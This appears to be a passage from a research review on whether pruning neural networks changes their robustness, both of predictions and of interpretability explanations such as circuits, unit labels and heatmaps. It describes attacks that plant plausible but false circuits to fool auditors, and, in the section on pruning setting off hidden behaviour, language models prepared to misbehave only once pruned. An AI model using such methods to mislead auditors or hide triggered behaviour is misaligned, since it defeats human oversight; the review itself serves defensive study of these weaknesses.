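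The attack produced circuits that looked plausible but contained mostly different channels. For example, the original circuit for one head, a unit that detects round objects with a vertical axis, included channels for circular outlines and for vertical lines. After the attack, few of the original channels remained, though the head's picture still showed a circular outline. The new circuits reproduced the activations of their heads as well as the original circuits did, and AlexNet's accuracy did not noticeably change, so an auditor who checked both would have found nothing wrong. Changing the sparsity did not undo this attack, although it had undone ProxPulse.

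In the published version of their paper, Nanfack, Eickenberg and Belilovsky (2026) report that the correlation between the kernel scores before and after the attack fell from nearly perfect to about 0.6. Attacking many circuits together was harder than attacking one at a time. In a joint attack on 30 circuits, accuracy fell by 0.7 percentage points and at least one circuit barely changed. Success against a single unit therefore overstates what an attacker could do to a whole layer, as it does with probe images.

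ProxPulse failed against circuits because it was not designed to affect the scores that decide which kernels remain, whereas CircuitBreaker succeeded because the attacker trained against those scores. A developer's pruning method also relies on a score, such as the absolute size of each weight, so someone who controls the training could in principle arrange for the weights behind a false explanation to score highly and so survive pruning. Neither version of the paper tests this on a network pruned for ordinary use.

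### When pruning sets off the hidden behaviour

Pruning can also make a manipulated model worse. In *Fewer Weights, More Problems*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2026) showed that an attacker can prepare a language model that misbehaves only after a user prunes it. *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks* (2026) reports a similar effect in image classifiers. These attacks change a model's behavior, not how an explanation method describes it. But they mean an auditor cannot assume that pruning a suspicious network makes it safer, or that an inspection of the unpruned network still holds after pruning.

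## Does resistance to attack rise with sparsity?

Many studies measure how resistance to attack changes as a network loses more of its weights, but nearly all test attacks on predictions. The closest equivalent for explanations is Fang and Choromanska's experiment, which removed increasing numbers of neurons from one layer of networks with heatmap backdoors. Suwal and colleagues examined heatmaps at several levels of sparsity, but without an attacker. No published study appears to have altered images to change labels or heatmaps across a range of sparsities.

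The results for predictions are still relevant, because both kinds of attack need small pixel changes to have a large effect deep inside the network. If pruning weakens that effect, the predicted class will be harder to change. A unit's label may also become harder to change, if the unit's activations stay as spread out as before. But an explanation can change while the prediction stays the same, so a network that resists misclassification might still have fragile explanations.

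### Linear classifiers and deeper networks

*Sparse DNNs with Improved Adversarial Robustness* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) measured resistance in two ways. The first, r∞, is accuracy on images in which the attacker has changed every pixel by a fixed amount ε. The second, r₂, is the average Euclidean size of the smallest change that makes the network misclassify an image, with images it already misclassifies counting as zero. Higher values of either measure mean more resistance.

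For a linear classifier that separates two classes with the score w·x, they prove that

r₂ = (t/2) × (w·d) ÷ ‖w‖₂ and r∞ ≤ (t/2) × (w·d) ÷ (ε‖w‖₁).

Here t is the clean accuracy, d is the difference between the average correctly classified images of the two classes, ‖w‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the weights and ‖w‖₁ is the sum of their absolute values. Suppose w and d are both (3, 1, 1, 1). Then w·d is 12, ‖w‖₂ is about 3.46 and ‖w‖₁ is 6. Pruning the three smallest weights lowers w·d to 9 and both norms to 3. If t and ε stay the same, the ratio in the formula for r₂ falls from 3.46 to 3, while the ratio in the limit on r∞ rises from 2 to 3. This is because an attacker who may change every pixel slightly has fewer useful pixels left, while an attacker with a Euclidean limit can concentrate the whole change on the one pixel that still has a nonzero weight.

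Experiments on handwritten digits were consistent with this. Guo and colleagues repeatedly removed a third of the remaining weights and retrained. Sparser linear classifiers resisted the per-pixel attack better, but their r₂ stayed the same or fell slightly. For a classifier that distinguishes 1s from 7s, r₂ fell from 2.010 to 2.001 after the first round of pruning, well before clean accuracy began to drop.

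In the nonlinear networks, two small ones for digits and two deeper ones for CIFAR-10, both measures instead rose with sparsity up to a threshold and then fell. Guo and colleagues support the rise with a theorem about how fast the gap between two class scores can change near an image. If pruning removes weights at random, their upper limit on this rate falls, on average, as sparsity rises. Judging by the outline of the proof, however, the limit falls because of the chance that pruning switches off every unit in the last hidden layer, which would give every image the same scores. That is very unlikely in a layer with many units, so the theorem probably explains little of the gain.

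They also tested sparse activations, using a training penalty that pushes activations towards zero. The table shows how resistance rose and then fell.

| Network | Inactive units in last hidden layer | Clean accuracy | r∞ | r₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | 45.3% | 98.20% | 28.6% | 1.32 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 75.9% | 98.27% | 39.9% | 1.59 |
| LeNet-300-100 | 95.2% | 97.96% | 21.0% | 1.14 |
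| LeNet-5 | 51.3% | 99.11% | 73.9% | 2.78 |
| LeNet-5 | 97.5% | 99.19% | 77.3% | 3.17 |
| LeNet-5 | 99.6% | 99.10% | 67.4% | 2.08 |

LeNet-5's r₂ rose by 14% and then fell to 25% below its starting value, while its clean accuracy varied by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Guo and colleagues warn against "over-pruning" and illustrate the danger with two very sparse networks from an earlier paper that two of them co-wrote. Removing 99.07% of LeNet-5's weights reduced the average change it tolerated from 2.72 to 1.74 and its r∞ from 78.9% to 67.9%. Pruning LeNet-300-100 to 98.21% sparsity raised its r∞ from 26.6% to 38.2% but lowered its r₂ from 1.39 to 1.11, so whether pruning made this network more robust depends on which kind of change the attacker is allowed to make.

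### Networks that have learned to resist attacks

Guo and colleagues pruned networks with ordinary training. *HYDRA* (Sehwag, Wang and colleagues, 2020) studied adversarial training and found that sparsity did more damage. The researchers trained a separate small VGG network from scratch at each level of sparsity. At 75% sparsity, ordinarily trained networks kept 92% of the dense network's clean accuracy, while adversarially trained networks kept only 74% of their robust accuracy, which is accuracy on attacked images. Adversarially trained networks kept 79% when the attack used in training and testing was weaker (ε = 2/255 instead of 8/255). Larger networks lost robust accuracy more slowly, but still faster than ordinarily trained networks lost clean accuracy.

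This experiment shows that a network needs more weights to learn robust classification than to learn ordinary classification. It says less about pruning a network that has already learned, which is what HYDRA, their own method, does. HYDRA works in four steps:

1. Train a dense network on attacked images.
2. Give each weight an importance score, initially in proportion to the weight itself.
3. Repeatedly attack the network that consists of only the highest-scoring weights, and adjust the scores to reduce its errors. The weights themselves stay fixed.
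4. Delete the weights with the lowest scores and fine-tune the rest on attacked images.

The table compares HYDRA with magnitude pruning and with sparse networks trained from scratch, all for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy at ε = 8/255. The dense network scored 82.7% and 51.9%.

| Method | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
|---|---|---|---|
| HYDRA | 80.5% / 49.5% | 78.9% / 48.7% | 73.2% / 41.7% |
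| Magnitude pruning | 78.8% / 47.7% | 76.7% / 45.2% | 63.2% / 34.1% |
| Sparse from scratch | 74.7% / 45.6% | 71.5% / 42.3% | 34.4% / 24.6% |

At 99% sparsity, HYDRA kept 89% of the dense network's clean accuracy and 80% of its robust accuracy. Removing whole filters was much more harmful than removing individual weights. Deleting half of VGG-16's filters by magnitude cut its robust accuracy from 51% to 34.7%, about as low as deleting 99% of its individual weights did.

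Some networks became more robust when pruned. On photographs of house numbers, HYDRA raised the robust accuracy of a Wide ResNet from 60.1% to 62.8% at 90% sparsity, but accuracy fell to 59.8% at 95% and 52.4% at 99%. Another experiment used a training method that lets software prove that no attack within the size limit can change a prediction. The share of images classified correctly with such a proof was 45.5% before pruning and stayed between 45.9% and 46.1% from 10% to 90% sparsity. A weak attack can't explain this plateau, because the proof covers every attack within the limit.

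### The argument that sparsity helps

*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (Wang, Liao and colleagues, 2020) concludes that sparsity "will not hurt but improve robustness". Its theorem uses the product of the layers' weight norms to set an upper limit on how fast the gap between two class scores can change. Pruning lowers those norms and so lowers the limit, but as with the earlier limit on curvature, a lower limit does not guarantee a more robust network.

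Their experiments are more informative. They adversarially trained several networks, pruned each in a single step to 30%, 60% or 90% sparsity with up to four methods, and adversarially retrained what was left. The results differ sharply between data sets. On CIFAR-10, only 4 of the 31 pruned networks had higher robust accuracy than the dense network, by at most about half a percentage point. On Tiny-ImageNet, a harder set of small photographs, 14 of 19 had higher robust accuracy. The clearest case is a ResNet18 pruned by removing the smallest weights across the whole network. Its robust accuracy rose steadily from 14.4% to 17.3% at 90% sparsity, and its clean accuracy rose slightly.

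Retraining may account for part of that gain, since the pruned networks had one more round of adversarial training than the dense network. A second experiment avoids this problem by resetting the surviving weights to their initial values before the main training. For VGG16 on CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 44.7% in the dense network, 45.6% at 30% and 60% sparsity, 45.2% at 80% and 90%, and 40.1% at 95%. The increase over the dense network was less than one point and did not grow with sparsity, so these results are better evidence that moderate sparsity does no harm than that more sparsity brings more robustness.

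### One attack for all the methods

These studies are hard to compare because each used its own attacks and training. Piras, Pintor and colleagues (2024) addressed this with a benchmark in *Adversarial Pruning*. They surveyed 26 methods for pruning networks while preserving robustness, and retested those with usable code on CIFAR-10 and on the photographs of house numbers. They attacked each network with AutoAttack, a set of four attacks that adjusts its own settings, at ε = 8/255.

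The table shows results for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, again with clean accuracy listed before robust accuracy. HARP resembles HYDRA but also learns how much to prune from each layer. RADMM shrinks weights through constrained optimisation, then deletes the smallest. PwoA fine-tunes the pruned network to imitate the robust original, without using attacked images.

| Method | Dense | 90% sparsity | 95% sparsity | 99% sparsity |
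|---|---|---|---|---|
| HARP | 81.3% / 49.5% | 83.4% / 45.4% | 83.4% / 45.7% | 83.1% / 45.5% |
| HYDRA | 79.3% / 46.9% | 76.7% / 43.3% | 76.2% / 42.5% | 72.2% / 38.8% |
| RADMM | 79.1% / 44.4% | 80.5% / 43.7% | 79.3% / 42.6% | 71.2% / 37.2% |
| PwoA | 81.3% / 49.5% | 83.3% / 45.4% | 82.6% / 41.3% | 76.3% / 29.0% |

At 90% sparsity, robust accuracy was already below the dense network's for all four methods, although clean accuracy had risen for three of them. Plain magnitude pruning did worse than most, with robust accuracies of 39.7%, 37.6% and 30.0% at the three sparsities. Using a simple formula to vary the share of deleted weights between layers raised these to 42.2%, 39.9% and 37.0%.

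When the methods removed filters instead of weights, the decline usually started at a lower sparsity. RADMM's robust accuracy was 42.7% with half the filters removed and 37.3% with 90% removed. TwinRep was an exception, as its robust accuracy was 44.3% with 90% of filters removed and 42.9% with 90% of weights removed.

The ranking of methods also changed with the strength of the attack. HARP was the most robust against small changes, FlyingBird against changes of around 8/255, and HYDRA against larger ones. A curve of robustness against sparsity therefore describes one attack strength and could look different at another.

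The benchmark begins at 90% weight sparsity, so it can't show whether robustness rose before it fell. *S2AP* (Piras, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports a newer sweep that starts at 80% and uses the same attack. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, HARP's robust accuracy was 48.9% at 80% sparsity, 49.5% at 90%, 48.3% at 95% and 42.2% at 99%. HYDRA's fell at each step, from 47.6% to 46.8%, 43.0% and 36.1%. The paper's own method, which makes the choice of deleted weights more stable, raised this network's robust accuracy by about 0.5 to 1.3 percentage points at every sparsity, but robust accuracy still fell at high sparsity.

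### Why the studies disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from how the networks were trained. An ordinarily trained network has almost no resistance to a strong attack, so pruning cannot reduce it much. Sehwag and colleagues' ordinarily trained VGG-16 classified 95% of clean images correctly and none of the attacked ones. An adversarially trained network classifies around 50% of attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly before pruning, so pruning can reduce its resistance much more. Guo and colleagues found gains in ordinarily trained networks, but they used attacks weak enough that differences in resistance could still be measured.

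The pruning criterion can matter even more than the amount of pruning. Sehwag and colleagues took the ordinary VGG-16, which had 0% robust accuracy, and searched for the half of its weights that would best withstand attack. The resulting network reached 43.5% robust accuracy without any fine-tuning. Deleting half the weights at random would be unlikely to achieve this. Because the search used attacked images to decide which weights to keep, it was itself a form of adversarial training, and the gain came more from the choice of weights than from the sparsity.

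Weak attacks also make pruning look better. Pavlitska, Grolig and Zöllner (2023), in *Relationship between Model Compression and Adversarial Robustness*, reviewed the conflicting evidence and found that the two main studies reporting that pruning improves robustness without adversarial training did not use projected gradient descent. One is by Guo and colleagues, and the other is *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness* (2021), which reports that removing filters or layers makes networks more robust but mainly tests them with a single-step attack. The review also describes an unpublished 2018 study, *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*, which found that pruning made ordinary networks less robust to single-step attacks and that projected gradient descent defeated both the pruned and the original networks.

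Even repeated-step attacks can make a network look more robust than it is. When Piras and colleagues retested published methods with AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 1.7 to 6.4 percentage points below the figures in the original papers, though some of the gap may come from differences in training. These gaps are larger than most of the gains that studies attribute to pruning. In *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026), a network at 80% sparsity outperformed its dense version at nearly every attack strength on two image collections. That result may also be overstated, because the repeated-step attack used only five or ten steps, and Piras and colleagues regard ten as a bare minimum. The paper also reports only one level of sparsity, so it does not show how resistance changes as sparsity increases.

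Small gains in robustness seem to remain under better testing. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) tested ordinarily trained networks with nine pruning methods, three strong attacks and compression of up to 64 times (about 98% sparsity). They built each attack on the pruned network, so the results do not depend on whether an attack made for the dense network also works on the pruned one. They found "sweet spots" where a smaller network was at least as robust, but no general rule that pruning protects against attack.

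The answer also depends on which network researchers compare the pruned one with. Pavlitska and colleagues note that a pruned network is often more robust than a network of the same size trained from scratch, as in the HYDRA results, but may still be less robust than the larger network it came from. An auditor who wants to know whether a developer's pruning made manipulation harder needs to compare the pruned network with that larger one. Retraining after pruning makes most networks more robust, so it affects both comparisons.

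### A plateau, then a drop

The evidence best supports a curve in which robust accuracy stays flat or rises slightly as sparsity increases, then falls increasingly fast. For weight pruning with retraining, the flat part often extends to 80% or 90% sparsity, and sometimes to 95%. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) reports fairly stable robust accuracy from 0% to 80% sparsity. On ImageNet, the benchmark's ResNet50 pruned with HARP had a robust accuracy of 23.4% at 90% sparsity, 22.9% at 95% and 12.6% at 99%. The drop usually starts at lower sparsity with filter pruning and at higher sparsity in larger networks.

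The early rise in resistance is less certain than the drop. It is common in ordinarily trained networks under weak attacks, but small or absent in most adversarially trained ones. Filter pruning may perform worse partly because compressible networks tend to have sensitive directions, as discussed earlier.

A similar pattern appears outside image classification. *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* (2025) studies programs that control simulated robots, and proves that pruning steadily lowers a guaranteed limit on how much an attack can affect them. In its experiments, robustness on a one-legged hopping robot rose until about 40% of the weights were removed, after which the robot got worse at its task. On a two-legged walker, robustness rose at first but collapsed past 50%. The guaranteed limit can keep improving while performance falls because a controller that barely reacts to its inputs is hard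 to disturb but does its job badly.

As sparsity rises in image classifiers, robustness usually starts to drop before clean accuracy does. Pavlitska and colleagues found this fairly consistently across the studies they reviewed. In the 2025 sweep, HYDRA's clean accuracy stayed between 80.5% and 80.9% from 80% to 99% sparsity, while its robust accuracy fell by more than 11 percentage points. On house numbers in the benchmark, a ResNet18 pruned to 99% sparsity with HARP had higher clean accuracy than the dense network (93.4% vs. 90.7%) but lower robust accuracy (34.4% vs. 42.1%).

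A likely reason is that robust classification is the harder task. The network must put each image, and every slightly altered version of it, on the correct side of the boundary between classes. Piras and colleagues argue that this requires a more complex boundary, which is harder to preserve with fewer weights. The order isn't universal, though. In the VGG16 that Wang and colleagues trained from reset weights, both measures fell at 95% sparsity, but clean accuracy lost a slightly larger share of its starting value.

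Developers normally prune a network as far as they can without losing accuracy, which could take it past the point where its robustness begins to fall. Frankle and Bau found that the number of labelled units held steady for about as long as accuracy did, so an auditor could still find a full set of labels in a network that had already become easier to attack.

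## Can a pruned network look robust because it has become less accurate?

Yes, an attack can succeed less often on a pruned network because pruning has already destroyed much of what the attack could have changed. Pruning can change both the numerator and the denominator of the attack success rate, so the rate can fall even when an auditor ends up with fewer correct labels than before.

### One attack, several success rates

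In an invented example, a dense (unpruned) layer has 512 units, 400 of them with labels. An attack changes 320 of the labels, a success rate of 80%. After a developer removes most of the filters, only 60 labelled units remain, all with their original labels. The attack now changes 36 of these labels, or 60%.

| | Dense layer | After filter pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled units | 400 | 60 |
| Labels that the attack changes | 320 | 36 |
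| Changed labels, as a share of labelled units in the layer | 80% | 60% |
| Changed labels, as a share of the original 512 units | 62.5% | 7% |
| Original labels missing or changed, as a share of 400 | 80% | 94% |
| Original labels still intact | 80 | 24 |

An auditor who wants to know what the original layer detected gets 80 correct labels from the dense layer under attack and only 24 from the pruned one, even though pruning seems to have made the labels somewhat more robust, judging by the third row.

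The 7% comes from counting every removed unit as one the attack failed to change. A researcher could do this by accident if the pruning software sets a filter's weights to zero but leaves its channel in place, so the layer still appears to have 512 units. Srivastava and colleagues report the percentage of tested units whose label changed. On the pruned layer, that definition gives 60%, which is correct for the remaining units but excludes the 340 labels that pruning removed.

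Whether those 340 labels matter depends on what the removed units did. If the units contributed nothing to the network's predictions, an auditor of the pruned network doesn't need their labels, and 60% is the right figure. If accuracy collapsed when the developer removed them, the network has lost abilities that the labels described. A reader cannot distinguish these cases by the success rate alone, and also needs the clean accuracy and the number of labels.

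### Pruning can leave behind the labels that were always hard to change

Even the fall from 80% to 60% does not prove that any unit became harder to manipulate. In the dense layer, 80 labels withstood the attack. If 24 of those are among the 60 labels that survived pruning, the attack changes the same 36 labels before and after pruning. If the 60 were instead a typical sample of the dense layer's labels, only about 12 of them would have withstood the attack before pruning, and pruning would have protected 12 more.

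Pruning may leave a network with a larger share of labels that resist manipulation. Colour labels resisted the probe-image attack better than object labels did, and heavy pruning of Frankle and Bau's networks was more likely to remove object and scene labels than colour labels.

Suppose a hypothetical layer has 80 object labels, all of which an attacker can change, and 20 colour labels, half of which the attacker can change. The attack's success rate is 90%. If pruning removes 60 object labels and no colour labels, the attacker can change all 20 remaining object labels and 10 of the 20 colour labels. The success rate falls to 75%, even though none of the remaining labels has become harder to change.

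Frankle and Bau also suggest that a heavily pruned network may lose accuracy because it learns fewer high-level concepts. If so, the lower accuracy and the lower attack success rate would have the same cause. Nobody has tested this by attacking their pruned networks.

### Units with nothing left to change

Weight pruning keeps the number of units the same, but it may leave some of them dead, meaning they give the same output for every image. This happens if pruning removes all the weights into a unit, or if the remaining weights never raise its activation above zero. No altered image can change a dead unit's activations, so the attack fails however large ε is.

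Whether a dead unit gets a label depends on how the labelling rule treats activations equal to the threshold. As Srivastava and colleagues write the rule, the mask includes every pixel whose activation is greater than or equal to the threshold. For a unit that always outputs zero, the threshold is also zero, so the mask covers every image, and each concept's IoU is the share of all pixels that the concept covers. If grey covered 20% of the pixels and no other concept covered more, the dead unit would get the label "grey" with an IoU of 0.2, five times the usual cutoff. An attacker could never change that label, so the unit could count as perfectly robust. A program that used "greater than" would instead produce an empty mask and leave the unit unlabelled.

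A unit that still responds, but at fewer than 0.5% of positions, has the same problem. The threshold must include the top 0.5% of activations, so it drops to zero, and under the first version of the rule the mask again covers everything. These consequences follow from the definitions, but no published experiment seems to have checked how often they occur in pruned networks.

Experimental evidence suggests that weak activations often receive meaningless labels. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divided each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges, from weakest to strongest. For each range, they searched for the combination of three concepts that best matched the places where the unit's activation fell in that range. The weakest range often received what they call a default label, such as "Black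 OR Blue OR Grey". Untrained networks received the same kind of label in every range, so a default label is not evidence that a unit has learned anything. In a sample of 128 units from ResNet-18, the weakest range had a default label 93% of the time, the second weakest had one 37% of the time, and the strongest never had one.

Requiring a higher IoU would not filter out these labels. The average IoU was 0.27 in the weakest range and 0.09 in the strongest, probably because a union of common colours covers so much of every image. La Rosa and colleagues studied unpruned networks, but a unit whose responses pruning has made weak and scattered could plausibly get a default label too. Such a label would probably withstand an attack that alters less than a tenth of the probe images, since its score depends on nearly all of them.

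Dead units also occur in ordinary networks. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel looked for them in 835 image classifiers in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*. They counted a unit as constant if its activation varied by less than 10⁻⁸ over the whole ImageNet training set. They found no constant units in 256 models, more than 1% in 89, and more than 5% in 22. They left constant units out of their interpretability score because such units have no behaviour to understand. Doing the same for heavily pruned networks could mislead. If 90 of a layer's 100 units died and the other ten kept a score of 0.9, the layer's average would still be 0.9.

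### A high interpretability score at 0.1% accuracy

Von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, applied Zimmermann and colleagues' interpretability score to pruned versions of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier. They removed individual weights, whole filters or input channels, with or without retraining the network afterwards. Without retraining, accuracy fell as low as 0.1%, the rate expected from random guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but networks with accuracy this low could score high on interpretability. The correlation between the score and the share of the network removed was 0.092, which is close to zero.

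The score comes from a test that researchers first gave to people. The participant sees nine images that strongly activate a unit, E⁺, and nine that activate it weakly, E⁻. Two more images follow, q⁺ and q⁻, and the participant has to say which of them activates the unit more strongly. Zimmermann and colleagues replaced the participant with DreamSim, a model that judges how similar two images look. If s(q, E) is the average similarity between image q and the images in E, the estimated probability of a correct answer is

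p = σ(α × [s(q⁺, E⁺) − s(q⁺, E⁻) − s(q⁻, E⁺) + s(q⁻, E⁻)]).

Here σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant that the researchers chose to match human results. If the two new images are equally similar to both sets, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 0.5, the same as guessing. If α times that expression is 3, p is about 0.95. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 such tests.

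The formula doesn't use class labels or predictions. Suppose a unit responds only to how much red an image contains. The images that activate it most might show fire engines and tomatoes, and those that activate it least might show the sea. Anyone could match a new red image to the first set, so the unit would score high even if the network misclassified the fire engines. Von Rad and Seuffert explain their result by arguing that a network that mainly distinguishes colours could classify images almost at random and still have units that are easy to predict. They do not consider this necessarily a flaw in the score, because predicting a unit's behaviour is a legitimate meaning of "interpretable".

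Zimmermann and colleagues' measurements support this explanation. They followed a ResNet-50 through 100 epochs, or passes through the training data. Before training, its units already scored above chance and depended heavily on colour. The average score jumped to around 0.93 in the first epoch, then declined as accuracy rose. They suspect that a network first learns simple detectors for colours and shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to understand. Among the 835 finished models, the more accurate ones also tended to score lower, with a correlation of about −0.5. If pruning raises a network's score, that may be because its units have gone back to detecting simpler things.

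The score is still a good measure of what it was designed to capture. For individual units, its correlation with human results was 0.80, close to the highest value possible given the noise in the human data. But Zimmermann and colleagues warn of safety risks if people mistake a high score for a sign that a model is trustworthy.

Scores were consistently low in the network's output layer, where each unit represents one class. In each of three pruned and retrained networks, the correlation between a class's accuracy and its unit's score was below 0.09. Von Rad and Seuffert had expected a closer link with accuracy in this layer. If a unit recognises its class well, most of its top images should belong to that class, which should make the matching test easy.

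Neither study included an attack. But colour labels are among the hardest for the probe-image attack to change. If pruning left a network with only colour detectors, it could therefore get a high interpretability score and a low attack success rate even if its predictions were no better than guesses.

Automated scores for language models have a similar weakness. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on randomly weighted versions of them. Another language model wrote an explanation of each feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activate the feature. In many settings, especially with larger models, the explanations scored about as well for the random models as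 for the trained ones. As a control, the researchers gave every token a new random representation each time it occurred, and the scores dropped to near chance.

The features of random models responded mostly to one token or a few, while those of trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A feature that responds to one token is easy to explain and check, so it can score well even in a model that cannot produce sensible text. Features in a language model that has lost most of its ability through pruning could score well for the same reason.

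Heap and colleagues also point out that one common measure, how much worse a model predicts text when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations, makes sense only for a trained model, because a random model predicts text very badly with or without the replacement. The same caution probably applies to the Gemma model described earlier. It kept its score for preserved output after Wanda pruning despite a very high perplexity, but the autoencoder may have preserved poor predictions.

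### When the attack has to preserve the prediction

Attacks on heatmaps usually have to leave the predicted class unchanged, so their success also depends on how easily the class changes. Suppose an attacker can change the heatmaps of 90 out of 100 photographs on both a dense network and a pruned one. On the dense network, 85 of those 90 photographs keep their class, so the attack succeeds 85% of the time. The pruned network is less confident, and its two highest class scores are often nearly equal, so only 55 of the 90 keep their class and the success rate falls to 55%.

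The pruned network's heatmaps are just as easy to change. The attacker changed both the heatmap and the prediction in 35 cases on the pruned network, compared with 5 on the dense network. These cases count as failed attacks, although they are arguably worse for the user. Ghorbani and colleagues' attack partly avoids this problem by choosing the most successful image that still receives the original class. On a network with unstable predictions, it might therefore produce smaller changes in the heatmap instead of outright failures.

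Lost accuracy can also make an attack look stronger. If a network is so damaged that it puts every image in the same class, an attacker can change an image in any way without altering the prediction. Researchers judge attacks on the weights partly by how little they reduce accuracy. If a network's accuracy is already at chance, an attacker could replace all its weights and still meet that criterion.

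Researchers often score only the images that a network classifies correctly, as Ghorbani and colleagues did in their main experiment. This avoids explaining mistakes, but it selects different images for each network. In the invented example below, the dense network classifies 900 images correctly and the pruned network only the 600 easier ones. The attacker can change 50% of the heatmaps for the easier images and 90% for the harder ones.

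| | Easier images scored | Harder images scored | Heatmaps changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense network | 600 | 300 | 300 + 270 = 570 | 63% |
| Pruned network | 600 | 0 | 300 | 50% |

The success rate falls by 13 percentage points, but it is 50% for both networks on the 600 images that both classify correctly. The images that drop out may also be the most important. In Khalid and colleagues' medical networks, pruning reduced accuracy on rare diseases earlier than on common ones, so a test of this kind would lose its rare cases first.

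### More robust but less accurate

The best-known report of pruned networks gaining robustness as they lost accuracy, which Pavlitska and colleagues cite in their 2023 review, is about attacks on predictions. It appears in an appendix to a short paper by Wang, Ding and colleagues (2018), *Adversarial Robustness of Pruned Neural Networks*. They trained a Wide ResNet on clean CIFAR-10 images and on images altered by projected gradient descent, and pruned its smallest weights. With 80% to 94% of the weights removed, the network was more robust than the original but less accurate on natural images.

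This differs from the counting errors above because the researchers compared accuracy on the attacked images, which a network can't improve by misclassifying clean ones. The pruned network therefore does seem to have become more resistant. The researchers suspect that a small network has too little capacity to handle both kinds of image, so handling attacked images leaves less capacity for clean ones. They left that idea for later work.

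The result is also an exception within the paper. The table shows other networks from the same study, with their accuracy under projected gradient descent attacks.

| Data and training | Removed | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, trained on repeated-step attacks | Nothing | 99.0% | 92.5% |
| | 94% of weights | 98.8% | 90.6% |
| | 65% of filters | 98.9% | 75.4% |
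| CIFAR-10, trained on single-step attacks | Nothing | 91.2% | 41.5% |
| | 94% of weights | 90.5% | 31.6% |
| | 60% of filters | 91.4% | 27.5% |
| CIFAR-10, trained on repeated-step attacks | Nothing | 87.3% | 47.1% |
| | 70% of weights | 87.5% | 47.3% |
| | 50% of filters | 87.3% | 47.8% |

In the first two groups, pruning hardly changed clean accuracy but reduced accuracy under attack, in one case by 17 percentage points. The 80% to 94% range for the last group appears only in a graph and a sentence of text. According to Pavlitska and colleagues, the paper remained unpublished because its experimental evidence was not solid enough. This result is not enough to establish a general effect of pruning.

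An attack success rate should be reported with clean accuracy, because a pruned network can have a lower success rate than a dense one and still give fewer correct answers under attack. Out of 100 images, the dense network in the last group classifies about 87 correctly before an attack and 47 during it. The attacker changes 40 of the 87 correct answers, a success rate of 46%. Two hypothetical pruned networks both have a success rate of 40%. One classifies 80 images correctly before the attack and 48 during it, and the other classifies 70 and 42. The first gives slightly more correct answers under attack than the dense network, while the second gives fewer both with and without an attack.

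### When the gain may be real

A network can lose accuracy and still gain real robustness. Adversarial training, the standard defence, also lowers accuracy. In Wang, Ding and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the unpruned Wide ResNet's clean accuracy from 95.2% to 87.3% and raised its accuracy under attack from 0.5% to 47.1%. Most people would still call that a real defence. Pruning should count as one too if it makes explanations much harder to manipulate and lowers accuracy by only a few points.

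The case for pruning is stronger when a pruned network keeps its accuracy and attacks succeed less often. The last group in the table includes two such networks, but the larger gain is only 0.7 percentage points, which chance differences in training could easily produce. The ResNet18 pruned on Tiny-ImageNet and Guo and colleagues' networks with moderately sparse activations, both described earlier, also became more robust without losing clean accuracy. Pavlitska and colleagues judge that the studies reporting a benefit from pruning alone, despite using weaker attacks, offer considerably more evidence than those reporting harm.

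Pruned networks can also stay accurate enough for a fair test. Von Rad and Seuffert removed 60% of GoogLeNet's parameters by pruning input channels, and the network reached 72.3% accuracy after retraining. An unpruned control, trained for 50 additional epochs, reached 72.1%. With 80% of the parameters removed, accuracy was 70.5%, higher than the original network's but lower than the control's, so extra training rather than pruning could explain the gain over the original.

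Frankle and Bau's ResNet-50 would be a good network for testing whether pruning really makes labels harder to manipulate. At about 83% sparsity, it was as accurate as the original and had about as many labelled units, so neither lost accuracy nor missing labels could explain a much lower success rate for the probe-image attack. Many of the labels had changed during pruning and retraining, so a shift towards colours might still explain some of the difference, but it could not explain a lower success rate among object and scene labels.

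## How should pruned and unpruned networks be compared?

Even if a pruned network has kept its accuracy and its labels, a low attack success rate may only mean that the attack was poorly suited to the network. Many studies use transfer attacks, in which altered images are built on one network and tried on another. In an adaptive attack, the attacker knows how the defence works and designs the attack for the defended network. The two kinds of attack can lead to very different conclusions about what pruning does.

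### Attacks carried between dense and compressed networks

*To Compress or Not to Compress* (Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2019) tested three kinds of attack. An attacker could build adversarial images on a compressed network and use them against that same network, build them on a public dense network to attack its compressed versions, or build them on a compressed network to attack the hidden original. It used weight pruning and quantization on two small networks, one for handwritten digits and one for CIFAR-10, and retrained the networks for at least 300 epochs.

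Attacks usually carried over between the original and lightly pruned networks. Images built on the dense network became slightly less effective as sparsity rose, up to roughly the point where clean accuracy began to fall. Images built on extremely sparse networks no longer fooled the dense one, but those networks had lost much of their accuracy. The paper's conclusion contradicts its results on heavily pruned networks. Quantization hardly mattered above 8 bits. At 4 bits it gave what the researchers describe as marginal protection, which they attribute to a cap on how large an activation can get.

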